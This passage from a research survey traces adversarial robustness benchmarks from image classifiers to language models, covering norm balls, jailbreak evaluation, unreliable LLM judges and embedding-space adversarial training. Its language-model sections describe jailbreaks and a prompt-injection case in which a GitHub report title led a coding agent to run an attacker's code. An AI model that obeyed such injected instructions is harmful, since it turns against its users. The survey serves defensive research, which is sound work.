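The three ResNet-50 rows isolate the effect of adversarial training. L-infinity training raised the average on unseen attacks from 1.6 to 10.0 percent, so $T$ is about 0.2. Clean accuracy can't explain the gain, because it fell by more than 20 points. The result is similar for ConvNeXt, a newer design. The l-infinity-trained ConvNeXt in the table averaged 22.3 percent on the unseen attacks, while an ordinary one of about the same size averaged 9.7 percent, despite its higher clean accuracy of 83.8 percent.

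Other methods did as well or better. The top network was DINOv2, a large vision model trained on a huge number of unlabelled images. ConvNeXt-V2-large averaged 19.2 percent despite having no l-infinity robustness. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that lp robustness and robustness to unseen attacks are correlated but distinct.

Norm-ball training seems to carry over best to attacks that spread many small changes across the picture, as attacks in the ball do. The l-infinity ViT kept 52.6 percent accuracy under an attack that makes small changes to the compressed JPEG version of a picture, but only 8.1 percent under Kaleidoscope. DINOv2 showed almost the reverse, with 14.3 percent under the JPEG attack and 46.2 percent under Kaleidoscope.

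Better training data can also improve the scores. On CIFAR-10, l-infinity training at 4/255 averaged 37.3 percent on unseen attacks. Adding PixMix, a technique that varies the training pictures, raised the average to 45.1 percent and improved clean accuracy by two points. PixMix alone reached 15 percent. In another comparison, the average rose from 41.5 to 51.5 percent when a network was trained on a synthetic dataset a thousand times larger, though with a smaller training budget. When a newer robust model resists more kinds of attack, its training data may therefore be part of the reason.

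These results are now mainly of historical interest. All the networks date from 2023 or earlier, and none is a large vision-language model, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems.

### Benefits when nobody is attacking

Robust training might also make a classifier more reliable in everyday use. Croce and colleagues tested the RobustBench models on three variations of CIFAR-10: images with common corruptions such as blur, a newly collected test set, and images from a different source. Models with higher robust accuracy classified more of these images correctly, but they often also had higher clean accuracy, which may explain much of the pattern.

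The results on corrupted images are stronger evidence that robustness carries over. Robust models tended to do significantly better on these images than ordinary models, especially if they had trained against l2 attacks. Clean accuracy can't explain the difference, since it is higher in ordinary models.

Robust accuracy also carried over to new images. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher robust accuracy on its variations. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained models on several kinds of image and tested them on another. Both the models' resistance to attacks and their certified robustness carried over, and the new images' visual similarity to the training images was a poor predictor of how well. These experiments changed the images but still confined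 the attacker to a norm ball, so they support only part of what the toy problem was meant to achieve.

Adversarially trained models do worse than ordinary ones under some changes of setting. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compares 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two designs, two norms and five budgets for each norm, with ordinary networks. The robust networks lost more accuracy on ObjectNet, a collection of images that show objects against unusual backgrounds, rotated, or from odd viewpoints, even after allowing for their lower clean accuracy. They had no such disadvantage on new pictures that kept the usual associations between objects and their surroundings. The robust networks probably depend more on those associations, such as the one between cows and grass, which doesn't help them recognise a cow on a beach.

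Models trained against l-infinity attacks are also often worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes should have low confidence when given an image of a house number or a patch of fabric. Croce and colleagues tested whether low confidence could identify such images, and found it less reliable in l-infinity models than in ordinary ones. Models trained against l2 attacks did about as well as ordinary ones. Extra training data could improve detection in ordinary models but did not bring similar improvements to robust ones.

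This weakness matters for security because an attacker who can submit anything does not have to start with a recognisable picture. Schott and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as a chosen digit with at least 90 percent confidence. This worked on both the ordinary MNIST network and the robust one, and people could not recognise the resulting pictures.

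Confidence can also be too low for a model's accuracy, as it was for most of the l-infinity models on RobustBench. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percent, compared with 4 percent for an ordinary model. A simple rescaling of the confidence values removed much, but not all, of the difference.

Robust training has another kind of benefit, in that it makes a network's gradients point towards features that people can see. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, used gradients to alter a picture of one thing, such as a dog, until a network's internal representation of it closely matched that of a picture of something else, such as a fish. With ordinary networks, the altered picture still looked almost exactly like the original, but with networks trained at an l2 budget of 3, recognisable parts of the target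 appeared, including a fish's fins and the texture of its skin.

Klabunde and colleagues found, however, that as robustness increased, pairs of networks classified ordinary pictures the same way less often. Using recognisable features evidently doesn't lead all robust networks to the same classifications, let alone to human ones.

Croce and colleagues also list transfer learning among the uses of lp robustness. In transfer learning, a network trained for one task becomes the starting point for another, and its features could be useful there even if the network offers little protection against an attacker. That is a good reason to study norm balls, though it is separate from security.

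### From random noise to a hostile attacker

Random noise is the case where theory most clearly supports the hypothesis. As *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains, increasing the size of the smallest l2 change that fools a network provably makes the network more robust to random noise. A linear classifier shows why. If a picture lies at a distance $r$ from the boundary between two labels, and each value receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the label changes with probability

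$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi(-r/\sigma) .$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the error rate is about 16 percent when the distance $r$ is 0.5 and about 2 percent when it is 1. The noise is usually much longer than either distance, but the effects of random changes to a linear classifier's input tend to mostly cancel out. An attacker making a change of the same length would point it directly at the boundary.

Weather and camera faults do not behave like Gaussian noise, so *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* recommends testing for them with other kinds of change. Kaufmann and colleagues compared random and adversarial versions of the same eight effects. With random settings, the effects did moderate damage, and networks that coped well with common corruptions also coped well with them. When they chose the settings with PGD, accuracy fell sharply, and the networks' relative performance looked more like it does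 under lp attacks. A network's robustness to ordinary snow is thus a poor guide to its robustness to adversarially placed snow, and norm-ball robustness is a better but still loose guide.

The average over eight attacks also overstates a defence's robustness, because an attacker can choose the one that works best. Norm-ball training made most of these attacks harder, but at least one still worked on more than nine pictures in ten. L-infinity training raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 1.6 to 10.0 percent, but its accuracy against such an attacker is at most 0.7 percent (last column of the table). For the l-infinity ViT, the average is 25.8 percent and the limit is 8.1 percent.

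## Attempts at more realistic benchmarks

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to keep using measurable tests, but with a wider set of "proxy metrics", quantities that a computer can calculate in place of rules such as "the picture must still show the same person". Ideally, one scale would run from undetectable changes to changes that begin to damage the content, and the designer of a defence would pick the point that matched the expected attacker. They recognised that this would be difficult because the best available measures of whether two pictures look alike were themselves neural networks, and the test was meant to measure how easily attackers can fool such networks.

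In the meantime, they recommended testing on held-out changes, as Kaufmann and colleagues later did with their benchmark. They expected the scores to be a limited guide, but more reliable than estimates of the worst case. Where attackers can submit almost any input, they advised researchers to solve one concrete threat before looking for a general test.

Most of the proposed replacements are harder than the norm ball to state, to search or to score.

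### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Two months after the critique, a group from Google Brain and OpenAI that included Goodfellow dropped the norm ball. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) suggested submitting photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and the output of generative models.

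A classifier in the contest answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. It may abstain on any attack, but it has to correctly label at least 80 percent of a private set of ordinary pictures. A single confident mistake on a valid picture breaks it. Attackers receive the code and the weights. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money, and the other half would go to attackers.

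No formula determines whether a picture clearly shows a bird or a bicycle, so people have to judge every attack. At least three people look at each picture, and they reject the attack unless all of them are certain that the picture shows one and not the other. The object must also be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half the picture. A defender who disagrees with the judges can appeal to a review board.

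Because of this work, each team could submit only ten attacks a day, or 900 in 90 days. Attackers who have the model can partly offset this limit by searching in private and submitting only their best pictures. The contest also records only whether a defence has been broken, which is a bigger drawback for researchers. Raising robust accuracy from 40 to 45 percent is a publishable result on a norm-ball benchmark, but in the contest the defence would fail both before and after the improvement.

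The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed sets of attacks: 1,000 images with small l-infinity changes, 100 with small l2 changes, and 1,000 that a program had rotated and shifted. They warned that success here might mean little, because adding random noise to each image and rounding the classifier's output to 0 or 1 stops the l-infinity and l2 attacks without making the classifier any better.

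The contest's code page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists a December 2019 entry that scored 100 percent against all three attacks while abstaining on a fifth of the pictures. The organisers wrote there that they were verifying the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The notice is still up, and the project's listing on Good First Issue, *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, dates the last code change to September 2020. The full contest appears never to have opened, so it produced no evidence about how long a defence would last against unrestricted attackers.

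### Rotations and moved brightness

The rotations and shifts in the warm-up are easier to search than a norm ball. An attack consists of an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. If the attacker may turn a picture by up to 30 degrees either way and move it by up to three pixels in each direction, there are 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 versions in whole degrees and pixels. A computer can try them all without using gradients, so hiding gradients doesn't protect a defence. Each version keeps the original picture's label, as it would in a norm ball.

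A threat model limited to rotating and shifting pictures covers very little of what an attacker might do. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) note in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* that developers can defend against such a narrow set of changes by adding rotated and shifted pictures to the training data.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, looked for one distance that would make shifts, rotations and distortions count as small. They chose the Wasserstein distance, which treats brightness like sand and measures the least work needed to rearrange one picture into another. Let $\Pi_{ij}$ be the amount moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $C_{ij}$ the distance between those pixels. After scaling each picture so that its brightness adds up to 1, the distance is

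$$d_W(x, x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \;\; \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = x'_j .$$

A distance of 0.1 could mean moving 10 percent of the brightness by one pixel.

Searching this ball is much harder because PGD has to return to the ball after every step, and even measuring how far a picture has moved is an optimisation problem. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, $\Pi$ has more than a million entries. Wong and colleagues therefore used an approximation and let brightness move only within a 5 by 5 square around each pixel. Their attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7 to 3 percent at a radius of 0.1. With adversarial training, accuracy under the attack was 76 percent.

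Hu and colleagues soon found a mistake in the threat model. It scales both pictures to the same total brightness, so dimming a picture counts as no change. When they divided every pixel value by 30, a digit classifier trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86 percent of the test set. They required the total brightness to stay the same and wrote a stronger attack. At a radius of about 0.1, the defended CIFAR-10 network was 82 percent accurate under the original attack and 20 percent accurate under the new one. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) traces part of the original attack's weakness to its approximation, which left pictures well inside the permitted distance.

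The interval method also fails to give useful certificates against Wasserstein attacks. It needs a narrow range for each pixel, but a small budget is enough to move all of any single pixel's intensity to its neighbours, or to fill the pixel from them. Every pixel's range therefore runs from its minimum to its maximum.

The gain in realism was also smaller than hoped. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel moves all its brightness a distance of about 1, so even this change lies far outside a ball of radius 0.1. Hu and colleagues trained networks at larger radii and tested them on ordinary alterations. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 35 to 70 percent for mildly blurred photographs and from 64 to 71 percent for photographs rotated by 20 degrees, but it fell for shifted photographs and smaller rotations.

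### Distances learned by a network

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried the kind of measure that Gilmer and colleagues had worried about. They used LPIPS, which compares a trained network's internal responses to two pictures. If $\phi(x)$ lists the responses of all the layers, suitably scaled, the attacker may make any change that satisfies

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 \le \epsilon .$$

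LPIPS distance matches human judgement quite well. Laidlaw and colleagues showed participants two pictures for one second each and asked whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. This is an average over many pictures, so the distance could still be wrong about particular ones.

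The search now involves two networks, one that classifies and one that defines the boundary of the ball. Neither the best small step nor the way back into the ball has a simple formula. The strongest attack replaces the boundary with a penalty, where $L$ measures how far the classifier is from the right answer:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) - \lambda \max\big(0, \; d(x, x') - \epsilon\big).$$

The attack adjusts $\lambda$ until it finds an adversarial image within the limit. On 100 ImageNet classes, it reduced even the most robust classifier to 2.4 percent accuracy.

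Training against a faster version of the attack also made the classifier more robust to other attacks. When an attacker could choose the best of five other attacks for each picture, the classifier kept 32.5 percent accuracy, compared with 12.3 percent after l2 training and 0.5 percent after l-infinity training. Training with a distance that better matches human vision therefore seems to work better, at least against attacks that people barely notice.

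The circularity is most obvious when one network both classifies the images and measures the distance. If a barely visible alteration changes its internal responses a lot, the alteration counts as large and may fall outside the ball, so an oversensitive network could face fewer permitted attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues trained some classifiers with one network in both roles, but measured robustness with a separate network, AlexNet, so that a classifier could not influence its own test.

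But attackers can also fool AlexNet. People still saw a dog in Klabunde and colleagues' altered dog picture, but a distance based on only one internal representation would place it close to the fish it imitated, and the benchmark would then label it "fish". LPIPS compares several layers, which should make such errors less likely, but the benchmark still relies on a network to determine which pictures share a label.

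### Patches

A patch attack may change one small area of an image in any way but must leave the rest untouched. The result is usually conspicuous, so Laidlaw and colleagues exclude patch attacks from their threat model. But a patch resembles what someone can do with a printed sticker more closely than a faint change to every pixel does.

Adversarial patches keep nearly all the conveniences of the norm ball. A size and a set of allowed positions define the task. The attacker can still follow the gradient, and after each step only has to restore the pixels outside the patch and clip those inside to the valid range. The original label remains correct as long as the patch doesn't hide the object. However, a good score is evidence of robustness only to patches of that size.

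### Tests without an attacker

Common corruptions are changes to images, such as blur, that occur without an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich published standard sets of corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 2019, and RobustBench has a leaderboard for them. Croce and colleagues calculate the score by averaging accuracy over all corruption types and severity levels. This doesn't require searching for a worst-case change, so the score is exact for those images.

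An average over types of image change is a sensible summary if the weather or the camera causes the changes. If an attacker can choose the type, it overstates robustness, as does the average over Kaufmann and colleagues' eight attacks.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, also remove the attacker but keep the norm ball. They measure probabilistic robustness, the chance that a classifier still gives the right answer after a random change $\delta$ within the ball:

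$$\text{PR}(x) = P_{\delta}\big(f(x + \delta) = y\big).$$

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a classifier stays correct when a picture is changed at random, and it can be estimated by sampling. If one random change in a million fools the classifier, its probabilistic robustness on that picture is 99.9999 percent, but its robust accuracy there is zero, because robust accuracy requires a correct answer under every allowed change. Zhang and colleagues argue that probabilistic robustness is often more useful, because many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level. That is reasonable for random faults, but not for an attacker who can search for a change that fools the classifier.

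PRBench compares ordinary adversarial training with methods designed for random input changes. Adversarial training usually did better on both robust accuracy and probabilistic robustness, while the specialised methods kept higher clean accuracy. Training against the worst change in the lp ball therefore usually helps with random changes too, but training against random changes doesn't generally help with the worst one.

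### Why the norm ball stayed

The table compares the tests. Its RobustBench entry counts are from 2021 and understate how often researchers test on common corruptions, since they can report those scores without submitting a model to RobustBench.

| Test | What the attacker may do | Finding the worst case | Deciding the right label | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | Change values within a budget | Approximate gradient search | Copied from the original | 101 RobustBench entries |
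| Bird-or-bicycle contest | Submit any clear picture of either | Open-ended | Unanimous human judges | Warm-up only |
| Rotations and shifts | Turn and move the picture | Try every version | Copied | Mostly a test alongside others |
| Wasserstein distance | Move brightness between pixels | Slow and approximate | Copied | "Much less studied" than lp, according to Hu and colleagues |
| Learned distance | Make changes that a network rates as small | Approximate search through two networks | Copied, if the network judges well | No RobustBench track in 2021 |
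| Patches | Repaint one area | Approximate gradient search | Copied, if the object stays visible | Planned by RobustBench in 2021 |
| Common corruptions | No attacker | Not needed | Copied | 26 RobustBench entries |
| Probabilistic robustness | No attacker | Random sampling | Copied | 229 models, all trained for PRBench |

Difficult scoring is a good explanation for what happened to the contest, the only test that needed people to judge every attack, but it can't explain what happened to the other benchmarks. For the Wasserstein and learned distances, searching for attacks was the larger problem. Early Wasserstein results, like many early norm-ball results, were unreliable because the attacks were too weak.

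Rotations, patches and corruptions are easy to search or need no search at all, but each covers a narrow range of changes. None of the alternatives is both broad and easy to use, which explains why no general replacement for the norm ball emerged. But narrowness doesn't explain why researchers preferred the norm ball to patches, for example, because the norm ball is narrow too.

Researchers probably kept using lp norms mainly out of habit. Croce and colleagues started their benchmark with l-infinity and l2 because they were "the most studied settings in the literature", and took their budgets from earlier papers. Half of the lp papers that Sen and colleagues surveyed also chose the norm because others used it. Researchers working on norm balls can use existing code and compare their results with dozens of others, while those who introduce a new threat model have no earlier results to compare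 with. Croce and colleagues planned to add threat models once they became "widely accepted", but it is harder for a threat model to become accepted without a leaderboard.

Researchers also had not agreed on a successor. Croce and colleagues listed four kinds of candidates: patches and other sparse changes, combinations of several lp norms, corruptions chosen by an attacker, and broad sets of changes unseen in training. Choosing among them would require knowing which attacks matter most, which remains unclear because few attacks on image classifiers have been recorded.

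Some researchers prefer a clean problem on scientific grounds. Goodfellow valued the norm ball because it was clear and difficult, and Croce and colleagues prioritised reliable scores over accepting every defence. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call small changes a "toy" problem on which progress has still been slow, partly because of poor evaluations. If researchers struggle to measure progress even on this simple problem, they have a reason to solve it first. This preference helps explain why rotations, which are simple but easier to defend against, did not replace the norm ball. It does less to explain why patches, which offer a similarly clean problem, did not replace it either.

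A combination of these explanations fits the evidence best. Technical difficulty held back the broad alternatives to the norm ball, and the narrow alternatives lost out because the norm ball already had baselines. Nobody has tested this directly, and a preference for clean problems is hard to separate from a preference for problems that already have code and a leaderboard.

### Starting from real attackers

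Research on spam and malware shows that a field can be organised around real attacks. Gilmer and colleagues single out work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling words that filters associate with spam, and designed a filter to resist this. A cleverer spammer could still defeat it, but it addressed something spammers were doing at the time.

In spam filtering, the attackers define the action space, so researchers don't have to guess at it. Scoring can also reflect the damage each mistake does. Losing an important email is worse than letting an advertisement through, and designers of spam filters already give the first mistake more weight. Designers can also adapt filters to current attacks, while a norm-ball defence normally has to withstand attacks that come later.

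When a benchmark uses real attacks, scores from different years are hard to compare, because a filter that stops this year's misspellings may be useless against next year's spam. Success against spam is also weak evidence of success against malware. Such a benchmark needs a steady supply of real attacks. Spammers had provided them for years before researchers began to study small changes to photographs, but researchers who study image classifiers have mostly had to invent the attackers themselves.

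## Robustness research on language models without a norm ball

Researchers who work on language models can study attacks that people actually attempt. Anyone who uses a chatbot can type whatever they like, and some people try to get answers that its developers have trained it to refuse. Researchers call text that gets past this training a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an attacker put instructions in the title of a report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a coding agent that read the title ran the attacker's code.

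Most research on these attacks lets the attacker submit any text, rather than restricting inputs to a norm ball. This matches what real attackers can do, but it makes it much harder to measure how well a defence works.

### What the norm ball had supplied

A norm ball keeps the attacker close to an original picture because the right answer depends on what the picture shows. Turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog isn't an interesting attack, since the label ought to change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, the final version of their paper on "toy" problems, explain that jailbreaks are different. A model should never give instructions for building a weapon, whatever the user has typed, so the attacker has no original text to stay near. The two requirements are

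$$f(x') = y \;\text{ for every } x' \in B_p(x, \epsilon), \qquad h(f(x)) = 0 \;\text{ for every text } x,$$

where $h$ is 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The requirement for images covers a small region around each test picture. The requirement for text covers everything that anyone could type, and nobody has a formula for $h$.

Text has no distance measure that tracks meaning, even where closeness would be useful. "Take two tablets a day" and "Take ten tablets a day" differ by one word, but the second could be a fatal dose. "Have one pill each morning and another at night" shares almost no words with the first instruction but means nearly the same thing. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of text and of changes that preserve its meaning.

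The budget $\epsilon$ had also put every attack on one scale. Attacks on language models lack a common scale because they differ in how many times they query the model, how much computing they use and whether a person helps. The number of attempts alone can change a result. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts looks almost perfectly safe against an attacker who tries once, but if the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 800 times has about a 55 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Some attackers can also modify the model itself, because the developers of open-weight models publish the weights. Rando and colleagues note that researchers now also consider attackers who retrain a model. Retraining would have been a trivial way to defeat an image classifier.

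Searching for attacks also became harder. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The gradient shows how the output would change if an embedding moved slightly. But an attacker who types text can only replace one token with another, and there may be no token in the direction the gradient indicates. Trying every text is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The ball around a small picture was also far too large to search exhaustively, but the attacker could follow the gradient within it.

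The attacker also needs something to maximise, often the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to the request. This is only a rough guide, since a model can agree and then say nothing harmful, or give a harmful answer that begins differently. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random, and say that people still find better attacks than automated methods do. That gap may have narrowed. Chen and colleagues tested automated attacks that used one language model to rewrite text aimed at another. On a benchmark of simple instructions, these attacks always succeeded against undefended models within 800 attempts.

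In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, and doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model. He accepted that text might be easier to defend, because the attacker has far fewer options at each position, but a defence would be of limited use if nobody could tell that it worked.

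### Who decides that an attack has worked

An image classifier has made a mistake if its answer differs from the original label, but scoring a jailbreak requires deciding whether the model's answer is harmful. Early studies searched the answers for particular phrases. Researchers now usually have another language model, called a judge, make the decision.

Rando and colleagues object that using a model as the judge is circular, because it relies on another model to identify harm when harm itself is undefined. Attackers may also be able to fool the judge. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, the two will miss the same harmful answers, and the measured failure rate will be close to zero even though harmful answers get through.

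Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, traced sources of error from choosing the requests to judging the answers. They found small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation set-ups, which can sometimes make fair comparison of attacks and defences impossible. If an attack's true success rate is 50 percent and it is tested on only 100 requests, chance alone can easily move the measured rate by ten points in either direction. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the same margin is one point.

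*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human raters. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, both directly and with four kinds of attack. People then rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 answers themselves and used an outside labelling service for the rest. They checked 90 of the service's ratings and agreed with 95 percent.

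The main comparison used 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right half the time. The four judges did only slightly better on average. One judge's accuracy on answers to direct requests was 45 percent for one model and 58 percent for another. Changing the score threshold for calling an answer harmful would not have helped much. On one model's answers, the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one 48 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

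People rated only answers that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already called harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals. These figures therefore don't show that judges would be guessing on all answers. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would call every answer in the comparison harmful and score 50 percent, however good it was at recognising refusals. All four judges also date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

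An attack's score still depends on which answers a judge flags. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or 22 percent, although its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. These mistakes favour attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attack that collects 10,000 harmless answers is almost certain to count as a success. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful.

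The researchers suggest collecting several flagged answers to each request. If 22 percent of flagged answers are truly harmful and the errors are independent, a set of ten will include at least one harmful answer about 92 percent of the time. But a judge may make the same error on all ten answers to a request. They also offer a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that judges handled best, which raises average accuracy to 70 percent. Its scores are more reliable, but it only tests for harms that are easy to recognise.

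Even the human ratings are a proxy for harm. They record whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. Judging whether dangerous instructions would work takes expertise that most raters lack.

### Two calls for better-defined problems

In 2025, two groups that included veterans of image robustness research warned that work on language models was repeating that field's mistakes under worse conditions. Schwinn and colleagues think that earlier robustness research pursued better scores at the expense of rigorous tests. They propose breaking the task of keeping language models safe under attack into simpler problems, with results that other groups can measure, reproduce and compare. They regard lp constraints as tractable but incomplete, so they don't propose returning to the old benchmark.

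Rando and colleagues examine six areas of research and argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Machine unlearning, for example, has become harder to define. It used to mean removing the influence of one training example, so that the result was indistinguishable from a model that had never seen it, and exact methods for this exist. With language models it often means removing a whole subject, such as biological weapons, while keeping the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. Nobody can say precisely where the line between the two falls, and training a comparison model without the subject would be very expensive.

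Randomized smoothing can prove that an answer is stable because the norm ball defines exactly which changes the proof has to cover. Without such a limit, developers defend language models by training against known attacks, adding filters or altering the input at random, and nobody can calculate how much protection this provides. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

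Rando and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that the field has matured, since researchers always knew that the norm ball was a simplification and are now working on the real problem. They could have invented simplified versions for text, such as allowing changes only to a fixed number of words at the start, but mostly chose not to. Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain answers in every situation. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split one harmful question into several harmless ones.

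A third objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but say that most models still produce harmful answers under a determined attack. They also doubt that anyone can reliably track the improvement while evaluations are so weak.

Rando and colleagues conclude that papers should say whether they address practical security or aim to advance scientific understanding. A security paper can usefully show that an attack causes clear and immediate harm, even if nobody can define harm exactly. A scientific paper should choose a formal problem with a definite answer, as research on lp-bounded perturbations did. They see little hope for progress on vaguer problems if researchers can't make progress on formal ones.

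That last step is less secure than the rest, because a well-defined problem can still be harder than a realistic one. Carlini suggested in his talk that the norm-ball problem may have been too hard, since it gives the attacker full access to the model and control over every pixel. A company that keeps its model's weights secret and limits the number of attempts faces a weaker attacker. Slow progress on images is a reason for caution about language models, but it doesn't show that they can't be defended.

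Image researchers had RobustBench, which tested every entry in the same way, while language model researchers used many versions of the same attacks that differed in small but important details. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) responds to their complaint about evaluation by collecting attacks, defences and datasets in one set of tools, and a companion package reproduces 13 judges from earlier work. Users get a warning when their settings differ from the established ones. This makes results easier to compare, but the judges can still be wrong about what is harmful.

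### The ball returns inside the model

Attackers can type anything into a language model, but some defenders returned to the norm ball to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. This training needs new attacks at every step, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that generating them as text often takes too much computation. These defenders perturb embeddings instead. Embeddings are lists of numbers, like pixel values, so a program can change them gradually by following the gradient.

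Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, set out the usual method. Let $E(x)$ be the embeddings of a harmful request with $n$ tokens, and $y$ a harmful answer to it. PGD looks for the changes that make this answer most likely:

$$\max_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n} \; \log p_\theta\big(y \mid E(x) + \delta\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \;\text{ for every token } i .$$

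The training program then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make a safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely, even with the altered embeddings. It also trains on ordinary questions to keep the model useful. The inner search, the ball and the alternation between attack and defence all come from Mądry and colleagues' work on images.

Other researchers put the ball deeper in the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into an early part $f$, which turns the input into internal activations, and a later part $g$, which turns those into an output. The attacker changes the activations in between:

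$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i), \, y_i\big).$$

*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) notes that the norm in this kind of training is usually l2. Researchers also test models by changing their activations. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random changes of a fixed size to a model's activations to find where its safety training is fragile and then trains the model on similar changes.

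The ball around an image contains other images that someone could submit, but a user of a language model submits tokens, each with one fixed embedding. If the nearest other token is at a distance of 1 and the budget is 0.1, the ball around each embedding contains no other token, so the only text in the region is the original request. Activations have a similar limitation, since Casper and colleagues note that real inputs can't produce every internal state.

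For images, researchers defended the norm ball by arguing that robustness inside it is necessary, but not sufficient, for robustness to real attacks. That argument holds only if a real attacker can make every change in the ball. When the ball is drawn around a language model's embeddings, a typical attacker can make almost none of those changes, so a model that fails inside the ball may never fail on any text. Someone who has downloaded the weights can feed altered embeddings straight into the model, but they can also retrain it, which the ball doesn't cover.

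Casper and colleagues want to prepare a model for failures that nobody has found yet, and think that some of these may be easier to trigger from inside the network than by searching for the right input. They write that the threat they consider is "*not* an attacker that has access to the latent space". The ball is a training device, useful only if the resulting robustness carries over to real inputs.

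The evidence is mixed on whether training on changes to activations works better than training on changes to the input. Casper and colleagues compared the two, using many training runs to trace the best available combinations of clean accuracy and robustness to unseen attacks. For an ImageNet classifier, changing the activations brought a 68 percent greater improvement. For a model that detects descriptions of injuries in text, the advantage over changing the embeddings was only 1.1 percent. In some settings, training on changes to activations also made a language model more likely to show a harmful behaviour that they had planted in it.

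Fu and Wang give the first theoretical explanation of why training on altered embeddings should help against typed attacks. They prove an upper limit on a model's error under attack that falls as the training budget grows. The proof concerns a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems. Its attacker changes continuous numbers, so the proof doesn't cover the step from a continuous ball to a choice between separate tokens. The analysis led to an adjustment to the training method, which gave a better balance between safety and usefulness in tests on six language models and six kinds of jailbreak.

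Chen and colleagues tried training a model on altered embeddings to defend it against prompt injections, but abandoned the method. They limited the embedding attack by its number of steps rather than by a fixed radius, so this wasn't quite a test of the norm ball. Across six versions of the method, a set of fixed attacks succeeded 2.2 to 7.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent after training on simple text attacks. One version also cut the model's score on a test of general knowledge from about 46 to 26 percent. The experiment used a single small model and no adaptive attacks, so it shows only that the method can fail.

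### Measurable progress without a ball

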